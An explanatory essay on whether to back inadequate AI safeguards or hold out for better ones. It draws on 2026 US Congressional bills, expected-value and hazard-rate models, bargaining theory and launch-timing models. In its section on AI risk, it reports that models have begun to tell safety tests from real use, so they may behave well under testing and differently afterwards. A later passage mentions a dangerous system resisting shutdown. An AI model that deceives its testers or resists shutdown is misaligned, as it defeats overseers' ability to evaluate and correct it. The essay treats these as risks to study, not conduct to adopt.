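# When a severe threat justifies backing inadequate safeguards over holding out for better ones

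## What is the choice between a weak safeguard now and a better one later?

People who expect serious harm from a technology seldom get to pick the protection they want. More often, they must decide whether to accept a measure that would lower the danger a little or refuse it and press for a better one. This choice has long come up in arms control and public health. In the 2020s it also became common in disputes over artificial intelligence, where some of the people involved think the technology could kill everyone.

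Suppose a legislator wants mandatory safety testing, so that no company may release a powerful AI model until independent testers have examined it. Her colleagues instead offer a bill that only requires companies to publish what they do about safety. She thinks disclosure falls well short of what the danger calls for, but the bill can't pass without her vote.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was in roughly this position in 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she opposed a light-touch approach and called for independent testing. The broadest bill then before Congress, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

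The real bills were messier than the example of the simplified legislator, which is easier to reason about. A press release on Capitol Releases, a site that carries congressional statements, lists independent audits and incident reports among the requirements of the Obernolte–Trahan bill as introduced. Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Even so, Cantwell took her concerns about the Senate talks to social media, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

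### Three options, and the trouble with "better than nothing"

She can accept the disclosure bill, hold out, or do nothing. Holding out means refusing an inadequate safeguard to get a better one, so she votes no, drafts the testing bill, looks for cosponsors and bargains. Doing nothing means voting no and turning to other business. Her fallback is whatever she is left with if holding out fails.

Supporters of a weak bill usually argue that it is better than nothing. That may well be true, but the legislator also needs to know whether accepting it is better than holding out for a stronger one. Suppose that, on a rough scale, no law scores 0, disclosure scores 20 and mandatory testing scores 100. Accepting disclosure secures 20, while holding out yields 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the better choice depends on the odds of success. Opponents of weak bills often make the opposite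 mistake of comparing 20 with 100, as if holding out were certain to succeed.

Rejecting a weak safeguard doesn't always leave zero protection. If a federal bill fails in the United States, state laws stay in force, including California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure law. The value of a federal bill that overrides such laws is therefore what it adds minus what it removes. Existing protections can also be lost while people wait for better ones. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (2025) replied to three writers on AI policy (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball) who supported a ban on state AI laws because they expected a uniform federal regime to replace them. That amounts to giving up existing laws while holding out for a better one, and if the federal regime never arrives, the country has neither. The commentary granted that a preference for uniform national rules probably improves law on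 average, but argued that lawmakers should drop the preference wherever it stops doing so.

On the day of the vote, a legislator who is holding out for a better safeguard looks the same as one who is doing nothing. The difference is whether she has a way to get the better measure passed, such as allies, a draft, or an event that might shift votes. Without one, she will get the same result as a legislator who has lost interest.

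### What makes a safeguard inadequate

An inadequate safeguard lowers a risk but leaves it above the level its own backers consider acceptable. People judge this by their own standards, so not everyone faces a dilemma. A colleague who thinks AI is harmless will find the disclosure bill excessive, and one who thinks disclosure is enough will happily vote for it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the question of how much risk is acceptable with a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, but nobody can demand zero risk either, since even crossing a street carries a minute chance of setting off a disaster. The acceptable level must therefore lie somewhere in between. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term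 "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept before calling for a halt to AI development. He put his own at 2 percent, because other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might help against them. Häggström gives no figure for himself, saying only that his is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

He uses arithmetic to show how much the choice of threshold matters. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a heavy toll for one product, though he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses and does not rest his case on this one. He also warns against applying a threshold to one model at a time. If every release carried a separate 2 percent chance of extinction, the cumulative chance would pass 50 percent at the 35th release.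 A safeguard that looks adequate for a single model can therefore be badly inadequate for an industry that keeps releasing models.

Letting the backers set the standard is uncomfortable because the lives at stake are mostly other people's. Häggström considers borrowing informed consent from medicine but finds that it fits poorly, since giving every person a veto would block any large project, and consent means little without one. He settles on democratic consent, which would require elections fought over AI risk and voters who understood it, and he thinks neither condition holds. Meanwhile, he thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small.

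The legislator can't calculate an answer from any of this, so she has to use her own judgement as a representative. Two members who agree on exactly what the disclosure bill would do can still disagree about whether it is inadequate.

### What accepting and refusing commit a person to

To accept a safeguard is to vote for it, sign it or work under it. To endorse it is to say that it is good enough. People often do the former without the latter. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about SB 1047, a California bill on liability for AI catastrophes, just after late amendments had weakened it. The state attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, only to take "reasonable care". Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed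 into law*, went through the damage, said that none of it was to the good, and urged the governor to sign anyway. (The governor vetoed the bill.)

Critics of a weak safeguard can sometimes negotiate for a better one instead of either accepting it or holding out. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the first public draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill did too little. The sponsors revised the bill after talks with critics, who got a better version without first having to defeat the weak one. Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, then praised the new version's stronger auditing and narrower override of state laws, but said in the same statement, carried by Capitol Releases, that the text still needed improvement.

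Holding out is also different from a pause in AI development. A pause stops or slows the technology while people work on making it safe. A legislator who holds out delays only a rule. Companies keep building, and people remain exposed to whatever the rule would have prevented. When House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not impose a moratorium because the country would lose its edge to China, he was answering a proposal for a pause. His objection does not apply to a senator who rejects a disclosure bill because she wants testing. A pause may be the better safeguard that someone is holding out for, but the arguments for and against pausing differ from those for and against holding out.

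Holding out for a better safeguard is also different from waiting for proof that the danger is real. The legislator in the example already believes in the danger and disputes only the remedy. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted an international panel of experts on the separate problem of when to act on limited evidence: early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

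### Why some people think AI calls for safeguards at all

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train a very large model on text and other data, then use examples and rewards to train it further to be useful and avoid harm. Developers don't write the model's goals in by hand, and no one can yet tell with much confidence what goals it has after training.

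Häggström's case for fearing catastrophe starts from the claim that machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control are possible and may come soon. Unless developers align such a machine's goals with human ones, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. Staying in operation and gathering resources would help with almost any goal, so a machine could come into conflict with people without hating them. Häggström thinks the timing is the part of the argument most open to reasonable dispute. He notes that even Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

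In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew together the work of more than 100 experts. Its press release, carried by Vietnam Investment Review as *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026), highlights rapid gains in mathematics and coding. Those gains continued, and by late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Safeguards have improved more slowly. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) summarises the report as finding that technical safeguards are getting better but still have significant limitations. Models have also begun to distinguish safety tests from real use, according to a digest by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

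That last point also matters for the legislator's preferred bill, which would mandate testing. A model that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards, and Häggström argues that testing is close to circular once models can deceive their testers. By his standard, mandatory testing would also be an inadequate safeguard. The bill she prefers is stronger than disclosure, but it may still not be enough to ensure safety.

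### Where the choice arises in AI

People who fear AI have to decide whether to support a developer they consider less reckless than its rivals. They can work for it or fund it because they think someone worse would otherwise lead, or they can refuse and press the whole industry to adopt stricter standards.

Legislators and campaigners face this choice when a weak bill has the votes to pass, as in the opening example. They can back it or try to win votes for a stronger one.

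AI companies face this choice when their safety techniques work only partly. A developer can release a model with the safeguards it has, or hold the model back while less careful competitors release theirs. Anthropic has had to deal with this problem in its own safety policy.

### Four facts on which the choice turns

In all of these cases, a person needs to know how much the weak safeguard protects compared with the fallback. A disclosure rule by itself doesn't stop any release, but it might change what companies do. Marcus argued that the weakened SB 1047 would be worth having if the threat of liability made even one company think harder, and the prospect of publishing an embarrassing safety plan could have a similar effect. It is hard to know in advance whether such effects are large.

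The person also needs to estimate how likely the better safeguard is, and in Congress that likelihood changed considerably within a few weeks. At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had come to a standstill. In October, Cantwell published the alternative she wanted, with federal standards and continuous testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers should not release covered models before an independent audit. But these were principles, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that they came without legislative text and left enforcement for later. In November, the Democrats won both chambers. They were preparing bills to require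 independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Holding out was now clearly more likely to succeed than it had been in September, but President Trump, who had called the alarm over AI a "hoax", could still veto a bill.

Accepting the weak measure may raise or lower those odds. Marcus warned that if SB 1047 passed, legislators would be tempted to think AI had "been taken care of". Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* raised the same concern about the weakened bill. Marcus still wanted the bill passed, partly because he thought its defeat would convince people that the technology companies always win, and later efforts would suffer. Trahan said her bill should "just be the start". These are all predictions from people arguing for or against a particular bill, and they offer little evidence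 either way.

Finally, the choice depends on whether the weak offer will still be available later. If it will, the legislator can try for testing, fail, and come back for disclosure, having lost only the time in between. Otherwise, her refusal is final. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by mid-September there was almost no time left to act before the elections. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that any committee vote would have to wait for the short session between the election and the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the Republican sponsors will be in the minority, and the new bills may not offer the same terms.

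## How do the odds decide between accepting and holding out?

The four facts the legislator needs fit into a short calculation. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI bill, so the calculation uses round guesses and is only an illustration. It still shows which seemingly important disagreements change the answer.

### The calculation

Suppose the disclosure bill would remove 30 percent of each year's risk of catastrophe (e) and mandatory testing would remove 90 percent (E). Holding out brings no new protection for three years (T), and then has a 40 percent chance of success (p). If she accepts disclosure instead, there is still a 20 percent chance (q) that testing arrives after the same three years. The comparison covers those three years and the ten that follow (L).

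The unit is one year's worth of risk reduction. A safeguard that removed all the risk for one year would score 1, so three years of disclosure score 0.9.

If she accepts, she gets three years of disclosure, then ten years of either testing or more disclosure:

eT + L × (qE + (1 − q)e) = 0.9 + 10 × (0.18 + 0.24) = 5.1

If she holds out and the weak offer lapses, she gets ten years of testing if she wins and nothing if she loses:

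L × pE = 10 × 0.36 = 3.6

If the weak offer stays open, losing means she gets disclosure after all, three years late:

L × (pE + (1 − p)e) = 10 × (0.36 + 0.18) = 5.4

So accepting wins by 5.1 to 3.6 if the offer lapses and loses by 5.4 to 5.1 if it doesn't. The danger and the two safeguards are the same in both cases. Two legislators could agree about them and still vote opposite ways because only one of them expects the sponsors to be back next year.

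The answer is just as sensitive to q. If disclosure is a stepping stone, a weak measure that makes a stronger one more likely, q might be 50 percent. Accepting then scores 6.9 and beats holding out either way. (How often weak laws really work like this is an empirical matter, and a disputed one.)

A little rearranging shows what refusal actually buys. When the offer stays open, holding out is better if

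(p − q) × L × (E − e) > eT

With these numbers, holding out is better only if p exceeds q by more than 15 percentage points. Arguments about holding out usually address only p, by asking whether the stronger bill can pass. But if testing has a 40 percent chance after a refusal and a 35 percent chance after an acceptance, refusing adds only five points and means three years without disclosure, so accepting is better. If the offer lapses, the required gap is much larger. With q at 20 percent, p would have to reach about 57 percent.

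It is usually uncertain whether a real offer will stay open. If the disclosure bill has some chance of returning after a failed attempt at testing, holding out scores between 3.6 and 5.4, and it matches accepting only when that chance is about 83 percent. Holding out because "we can always come back to it" therefore requires fairly high confidence that the bill will return.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) gives some idea of how often defeated measures come back. It uses records of local referendums on buying and protecting open land in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. To separate the effect of losing from other differences between towns, it compares places where a measure barely failed with places where one barely passed. Nearly half of the narrow losers tried again within five years, and over a quarter passed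 a later measure. At a return rate of 28 percent, holding out would be worth about 4.1 to the legislator, well below 5.1. Towns that lost also tended to ask for less money the next time, though this pattern was weaker among the close votes.

The rate for a town buying a farm may not carry over to Congress. Parts of a bill can also be proposed separately. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the Obernolte–Trahan bill's ideas on audits and transparency reports reappeared in a stand-alone House bill in July 2026, about six weeks after the first draft.

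### Why the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Multiplying these scores by the yearly chance of catastrophe and the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths averted. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year and would kill eight billion people, accepting averts 408 million expected deaths and holding out with the offer open averts 432 million. If it would kill eight thousand, the figures are 408 and 432. The death toll multiplies every score equally, so it can't change which option averts more deaths.

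This undercuts a kind of argument that both sides use. One side says the stakes are too high to turn down any help, and the other says they are too high to settle for a half measure. High stakes support neither conclusion. The choice depends on e, E, p, q, the two periods of time and what happens to the weak offer.

Severity does matter for other decisions. The options differ by 24 lives in the small disaster and 24 million in the large one, so getting the choice right deserves far more effort in the large one. Severity also matters when the safeguards impose burdens that the calculation leaves out, such as expense, lost innovation and lost freedom. Those burdens don't grow with the death toll, so a severe threat can easily justify testing despite them, but it doesn't settle whether the legislator should accept disclosure first.

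### When the danger is high enough to end things early

Adding up yearly risks works when they are small, but when they are large, the calculation has to account for the chance that a catastrophe in the second year leaves nobody for a third-year safeguard to protect. The standard tool for this is a hazard rate, the rate at which disaster strikes among worlds where it has not struck yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−ht). A hazard rate of 0.2 a year means an 18 percent chance of disaster within one year, and a rate of 1 means 63 percent.

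Disclosure cuts the hazard rate to 0.7h and testing cuts it to 0.1h. The chance of surviving all 13 years after accepting is

exp(−2.1h) × (0.2 × exp(−h) + 0.8 × exp(−7h))

and after holding out with the offer open it is

exp(−3h) × (0.4 × exp(−h) + 0.6 × exp(−7h))

If the offer lapses, the last term in the second formula becomes 0.6 × exp(−10h).

| Hazard rate | Chance of disaster in one unprotected year | Survival: accept | Survival: hold out, offer open | Survival: hold out, offer lapses |
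|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 85.5% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 23.7% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.91% | 0.74% | 0.73% |

A higher hazard rate makes the three unprotected years deadlier, which favours accepting, but it also makes a decade under a weak safeguard deadlier, which favours holding out for a strong one. At 0.2 a year, the chance of surviving a decade is 25 percent under disclosure and 82 percent under testing, so doubling the odds of getting testing is worth a risky wait. At 0.4, holding out is better even if the weak offer lapses, because ten years under disclosure leaves little chance of survival at that rate.

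At a hazard rate of 1 a year, the three-year wait matters most. Only 5 percent of worlds survive it without protection, against 12 percent with disclosure. Hardly anyone survives the following decade on disclosure alone, but accepting still comes out ahead because more worlds survive to the date when testing might arrive. This advantage depends entirely on q. If accepting disclosure ruled out testing for good, survival after accepting would drop from 0.91 percent to about 0.01 percent, and holding out would be far better.

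Few people who fear AI would put the hazard rate as high as the bottom row does. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, if it referred to these 13 years, would mean a hazard rate between roughly 0.01 and 0.02. At those rates the simple sum is a good guide, and the two choices differ by about half a percentage point if the offer stays open. The lower rows apply to people who expect disaster within a few years unless something changes, but even for them, being short of time isn't enough to justify accepting the offer. With these inputs and an offer that stays open, accepting becomes the better choice only at a hazard rate of about 0.74, which means a slightly more than 50 percent chance of disaster every year.

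A pause in AI development would need a different calculation, because that kind of delay can itself lower the danger.

### How a bad fallback shapes the offer

The calculation so far has taken the 30 percent offer as given, but a shrewd sponsor would consider the legislator's fallback before setting it. If refusal leaves her with no protection and the offer lapses, holding out scores 3.6. Accepting would score higher for any safeguard that removes more than about 16 percent of the yearly risk. A sponsor who knew her odds and wanted as little regulation as possible would therefore offer a safeguard that removes 17 percent.

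Negotiators call the fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton introduced the idea in *Getting to Yes*, and Subramanian, in *What is BATNA?*, ranks it among the most important things to know before a negotiation. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, warns that early accounts can seem to imply that a BATNA can't itself be a negotiated agreement. A legislator's BATNA would usually be a negotiated agreement, since her alternative to a deal with this Congress is a deal with the next.

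In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model a vote in which one official, the agenda setter, controls the proposal. The official puts a single spending plan to the voters, and if they reject it, a legal default applies. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters will tolerate. Voters can't hold out for the plan they would like best, because nobody else can put it on the ballot. So the official proposes the highest spending that a majority will still prefer to the default, and can propose more when the default is worse for voters.

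Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In a normal cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the old one's condition. But that condition strongly affects what the department can get through a vote. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one so expensive that every one of them would prefer something cheaper.

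*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates the point in terms of distance. It puts the status quo at 0 and supposes that the person with the veto cares only how far a policy is from her ideal. If her ideal is 10, she prefers any policy between 0 and 20 to the status quo, since even 19 is closer to 10 than 0 is. A proposer with more extreme preferences can therefore get her to accept almost twice what she wanted.

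Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal tested this on Oregon school budgets in *The twilight of the setter?*. School districts needed voters' approval to spend above a legal allowance, which grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to what the district had spent in 1916. Many districts had a tiny base or none, so a "no" vote threatened to leave the schools with almost nothing. From 1987 to 1990, under a state "safety net", a rejected budget fell back to at least the previous year's spending. They found that the safety net sharply limited the districts' ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

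State AI laws are the legislator's closest equivalent to Oregon's safety net. Suppose they already remove 20 percent of the yearly risk, and the disclosure bill would replace them, bringing the total reduction to 30 percent. Holding out then scores 5.4 even if the offer lapses, up from 3.6, and a federal safeguard must remove at least 33 percent of the risk to be worth accepting, up from 16 percent. The bill removes only 30 percent, so she should turn it down.

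State laws also worsen the other side's fallback. Supporters of a federal ban on such laws argued that without one, AI companies would have to design their products around the strictest state's rules, as Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* recounts. If they're right, the industry has its own reason to want a deal. That makes an override clause worth more to its sponsors than the laws it cancels today. It also stops states from raising the fallback with new laws during the next round of bargaining.

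People can also misjudge the fallback in the other direction. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, opposed the first draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill because it overrode too much state law, but he thought that many who rejected it out of hand had failed to see how urgent the matter was. Without a statute, he argued, the executive branch will deal with dangerous models case by case, using powers meant for other things. In June 2026 the administration used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. Bullock takes no firm view on whether that decision was wise, but he objects that the government was improvising, which he says is what happens in practice without a bill. Improvised federal action may be better or worse than no action, but people who vote no tend to picture a quiet status quo instead.

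### What makes an alternative credible

A better measure does not raise p if nobody is in a position to pass it. When one Democratic group in the House said that the Obernolte–Trahan draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", Bullock replied by asking which bill does. He wanted critics either to help fix the draft or to introduce a serious alternative. *How no-deal options can drive great deals*, an article on business negotiation, treats the no-deal option as something to arrange before talks begin.

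Timing also matters. The political scientist John Kingdon described policy change as the meeting of three streams: a problem that has people's attention, a workable solution, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. When they meet, a policy window opens, usually for a short time. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention often shifts before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so advocates may need to have one ready beforehand. They write that many windows open, but most close before anyone has the chance to use them.

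This means that a holdout with finished legislation has a higher p than one with only a list of principles, which is all Senator Cantwell had in October. It also makes the case in which the weak offer stays open look optimistic. If the push for testing fails because the public has lost interest in AI, the disclosure bill may well fail for the same reason. She would then lose both, and her score would be close to 3.6 even though the sponsors had promised to try again. A weak bill needs less momentum than a strong one, so it could still pass, but she shouldn't treat the two outcomes as independent.

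Accepting inadequate safeguards can also close a policy window. *Agenda Kebijakan*, a set of Indonesian lecture slides on Kingdon, lists reasons why windows close, the first being that participants feel a decision or new law has already solved the problem. Gary Marcus had the same worry about SB 1047. This worry corresponds to a low q in the calculation, which raises the value of refusing.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) summarises a 1989 model by Matthews in which the person with the veto can send a message before the proposer makes an offer. The message binds nobody and sending it carries no penalty, but it still affects the offer. Vetoers who want the least change threaten a veto, and the rest signal that they'll go along. The proposer then offers exactly what he wanted to those who signal agreement and a compromise to those who threaten. Some of those who made the threat veto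 the compromise anyway. If none of them ever did, the proposer would have no reason to concede anything.

That model has a single round, but legislators bargain repeatedly. If sponsors learn that a senator will take anything better than her fallback, they will keep offering her the bare minimum. Refusing once may change what they expect. In the example, refusing an offer that lapses leaves her with 3.6 instead of 5.1, a loss of 1.5. If her refusal leads the sponsors of the next comparable bill to offer 30 percent instead of 16, she gains 1.5 back. So even if her refusal works perfectly, she only breaks even after one more round and needs several to come out ahead. People who expect catastrophe soon should put little weight on this benefit. A reputation for refusing can also hurt her, because sponsors who decide that nothing will satisfy her will look for somebody else's vote.

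Holding out seems to have worked in the fight over state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on such laws after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a softened version. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes that version as a five-year pause with exceptions for children's safety and people's likenesses. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* observes that both times, supporters had tried to override state law without a meaningful federal standard. The next big offer, in June 2026, included safety frameworks and audits, and Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that overriding state law would require bipartisan compromise.

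The people who refused did get a better offer. In the meantime, though, Anthropic had announced Mythos in April 2026, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, and Trahan said this moved her to support a bill. The better offer could have come because refusal earned respect or because the danger became harder to ignore, and the sequence of events fits both explanations equally well.

### Judging the chance of getting something better

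The legislator can look up roughly what a disclosure bill requires, but she has to guess p, and everyone around her has a reason to guess it badly. Sponsors of the weak bill gain if she believes it's the last chance for years. They also know firsthand how hard even this bill was to get. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Trahan agreed, and someone who has been through that will probably find talk of a stronger bill naive.

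People holding out, by contrast, tend to overstate their odds. A legislator who publicly gives testing a 20 percent chance of passing signals to the sponsors that she'll give in, so she claims better odds, and eventually her own staff may believe her. Holdouts also tend to mistake a coalition that can block a bill for one that can pass one. The 99 to 1 vote united people who agreed about very little else. Transformer's list of opponents includes child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. They could all oppose the same clause, but it would be much harder for them to agree on who tests AI models and what happens when a model fails.

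Past attempts at similar laws are a reasonable starting point for estimating p. The closest case is digital privacy, where states also passed their own laws while Congress argued over whether to override them. That disagreement doomed recent federal privacy bills, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A legislator who starts from that record should set p fairly low, then revise it as events unfold.

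According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), in late September 2026 the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs. The law firm Covington gave the Obernolte–Trahan bill little chance of passing in its current form before the end of this Congress, but expected the pressure for a compromise to grow, as reported in PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance*. After the Democrats won both chambers, Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

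Suppose she starts out thinking testing has a 40 percent chance of passing within three years, which is odds of two to three. Then the Democrats win an election, a result she considers twice as likely if testing is going to pass in that time as if it isn't. Her odds double to four to three, or 57 percent. Holding out roughly breaks even at that probability when the weak offer lapses, so she might conclude that the election has settled her decision.

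Good news about the politics of AI raises the value of every option, including accepting, because a friendlier Congress could also add testing to a disclosure law. If the election doubles the odds of that, q rises from 20 to 33 percent. Accepting then scores 5.9, while holding out scores 5.1 if the offer lapses and 6.4 if it stays open. As before the election, accepting is better if the offer lapses, and holding out is better if it stays open.

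Evidence about the gap between p and q should change her mind. The gap is wide if a few swing members say privately that they'd vote for testing now but won't reopen the subject once a disclosure law passes. If the committee chair promises a testing bill next year whatever happens to disclosure, the gap is narrow and refusing gains her very little.

Each year that passes without a law is also evidence that one won't come. Suppose the 40 percent chance was spread evenly over the three years. If the first year passes without a law, the chance of getting one in the remaining two falls to 31 percent. After a second year without one, it falls to 18 percent, which is lower than the 20 percent chance she originally gave to getting testing after accepting disclosure. If the weak bill is still on offer by then, and her view of q hasn't changed, she should take it.

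## When does delaying a dangerous technology make it safer?

A developer or government has to choose between releasing a powerful AI system with today's imperfect safeguards and waiting for better ones. Waiting gives engineers time to improve the safeguards, unlike a delay in passing a bill.

The deployment risk, which is the one-off chance that releasing the system causes disaster, may fall during a delay. But a longer delay means more exposure to the background risk, which is the yearly chance of disaster while everyone waits. The background risk includes wars and pandemics, and some writers also count the ordinary deaths that a successful AI might have prevented.

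### The value of keeping a choice open

Environmental economists worked this problem out first. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version in 1974, and Claude Henry published another the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that can be preserved or turned into farmland. The owner can clear a preserved forest later, but she can't bring back a cleared one.

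Suppose farming would earn 50 in each of two periods. The intact forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, there is a 30 percent chance that a rare plant turns out to have medical uses, which would make the forest worth 200. Otherwise it is worth 10. Clearing the forest now brings 100, while preserving it for good brings 20 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 10 = 87, so clearing looks better.

The owner can also wait, find out about the plant and then decide. If the plant is valuable she keeps the forest, and if it isn't she clears it and earns 50 from farming:

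20 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 115

Waiting brings 15 more than clearing the forest at once. That gain is the option value of waiting, and it comes entirely from what she learns. If she learned nothing new by the second period, waiting would bring at most 87, and she should clear the forest now.

The value of being able to wait and learn, called option value, varies widely in practice. The OECD chapter cites research on Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a small survey about an Iowa lake, by contrast, option value was worth more than 75 percent of what people would pay for cleaner water.

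Releasing a powerful AI system may be as hard to undo as clearing a forest, since copies can spread and a dangerous system might resist shutdown. But waiting can also do permanent harm. The chapter's example is global warming, where delaying action avoids spending that society couldn't recover but allows warming that it can't reverse. Similarly, a later AI release can't help a patient who died during the delay. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify waiting, because the decision also depends on how fast each risk changes.

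### Binder's model

An AI system can become safer during a delay, unlike the forest, which stays the same while its owner learns about it. Binder built a minimal model of this in 2021, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

In Binder's model, humanity either reaches a good future or goes extinct. Until someone launches the AI, there is a constant background risk h. A launch at time t has a probability A(t) of being safe, and a safe launch ends the background risk for good. Success therefore requires surviving until the launch and then having the launch go well:

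chance of success = exp(−ht) × A(t)

Each year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion h, the background risk. It also raises A, the probability that the technology is safe at launch, by a proportion A′/A, where A′ is the yearly gain in that probability. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as A′/A is larger than h, so the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety has fallen to the background risk.

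To get a number, suppose that the deployment risk r falls at a steady rate k. The probability of safety is 1 − r, and it grows by kr a year. The best moment then comes when kr/(1 − r) = h, which rearranges to

r = h/(h + k)

The table applies this to a system with a 20 percent deployment risk today, so launching it immediately would give an 80 percent chance of success.

| Background risk (h) | Safety progress (k) | Launch when deployment risk reaches | Wait | Chance of success |
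|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | none | 80% |

In the formula, the ratio of safety progress to background risk determines the acceptable level of deployment risk, and today's deployment risk has no effect on it. Someone who puts today's risk at 90 percent should therefore launch at the same level of risk as someone who puts it at 20 percent, but would have to wait longer to reach it. People arguing publicly about AI seldom give a figure for either safety progress or background risk.

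In the last row, poor progress on safety becomes a reason to launch. This seems perverse, but it follows from the assumption that the background risk never goes away. If humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction every year and safety research achieves very little, waiting mostly adds danger. With no background risk, it would be best to wait until the deployment risk stopped falling.

The right value of h also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that fears destruction in a war may face a 1 percent yearly risk when humanity as a whole faces 0.1 percent. It would accept about nine times as much deployment risk as it would if it considered only humanity's survival, and a partly effective safety technique might be enough to persuade it to deploy.

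### What changes when ordinary deaths count

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped make AI a central concern for people who worry about human extinction. In a 2026 paper, he considers only people alive now and concludes that they may gain from deploying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, even at high risk. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

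He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

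Bostrom then allows for waiting. In his second model, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year before the launch, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and at a much lower rate m after a successful one. Expected life is greatest when the launch takes place at a deployment risk of

r = (h − m)/(h + k)

Since m is tiny, this formula is almost identical to Binder's. But h is now 2.5 percent, because every death counts as the kind of loss the launch might prevent. If deployment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months. Binder's model, with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, gives about 30 years. Both calculations assume practically the same danger from the AI and pace of safety work.

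Some of Bostrom's results are below.

| Yearly fall in deployment risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
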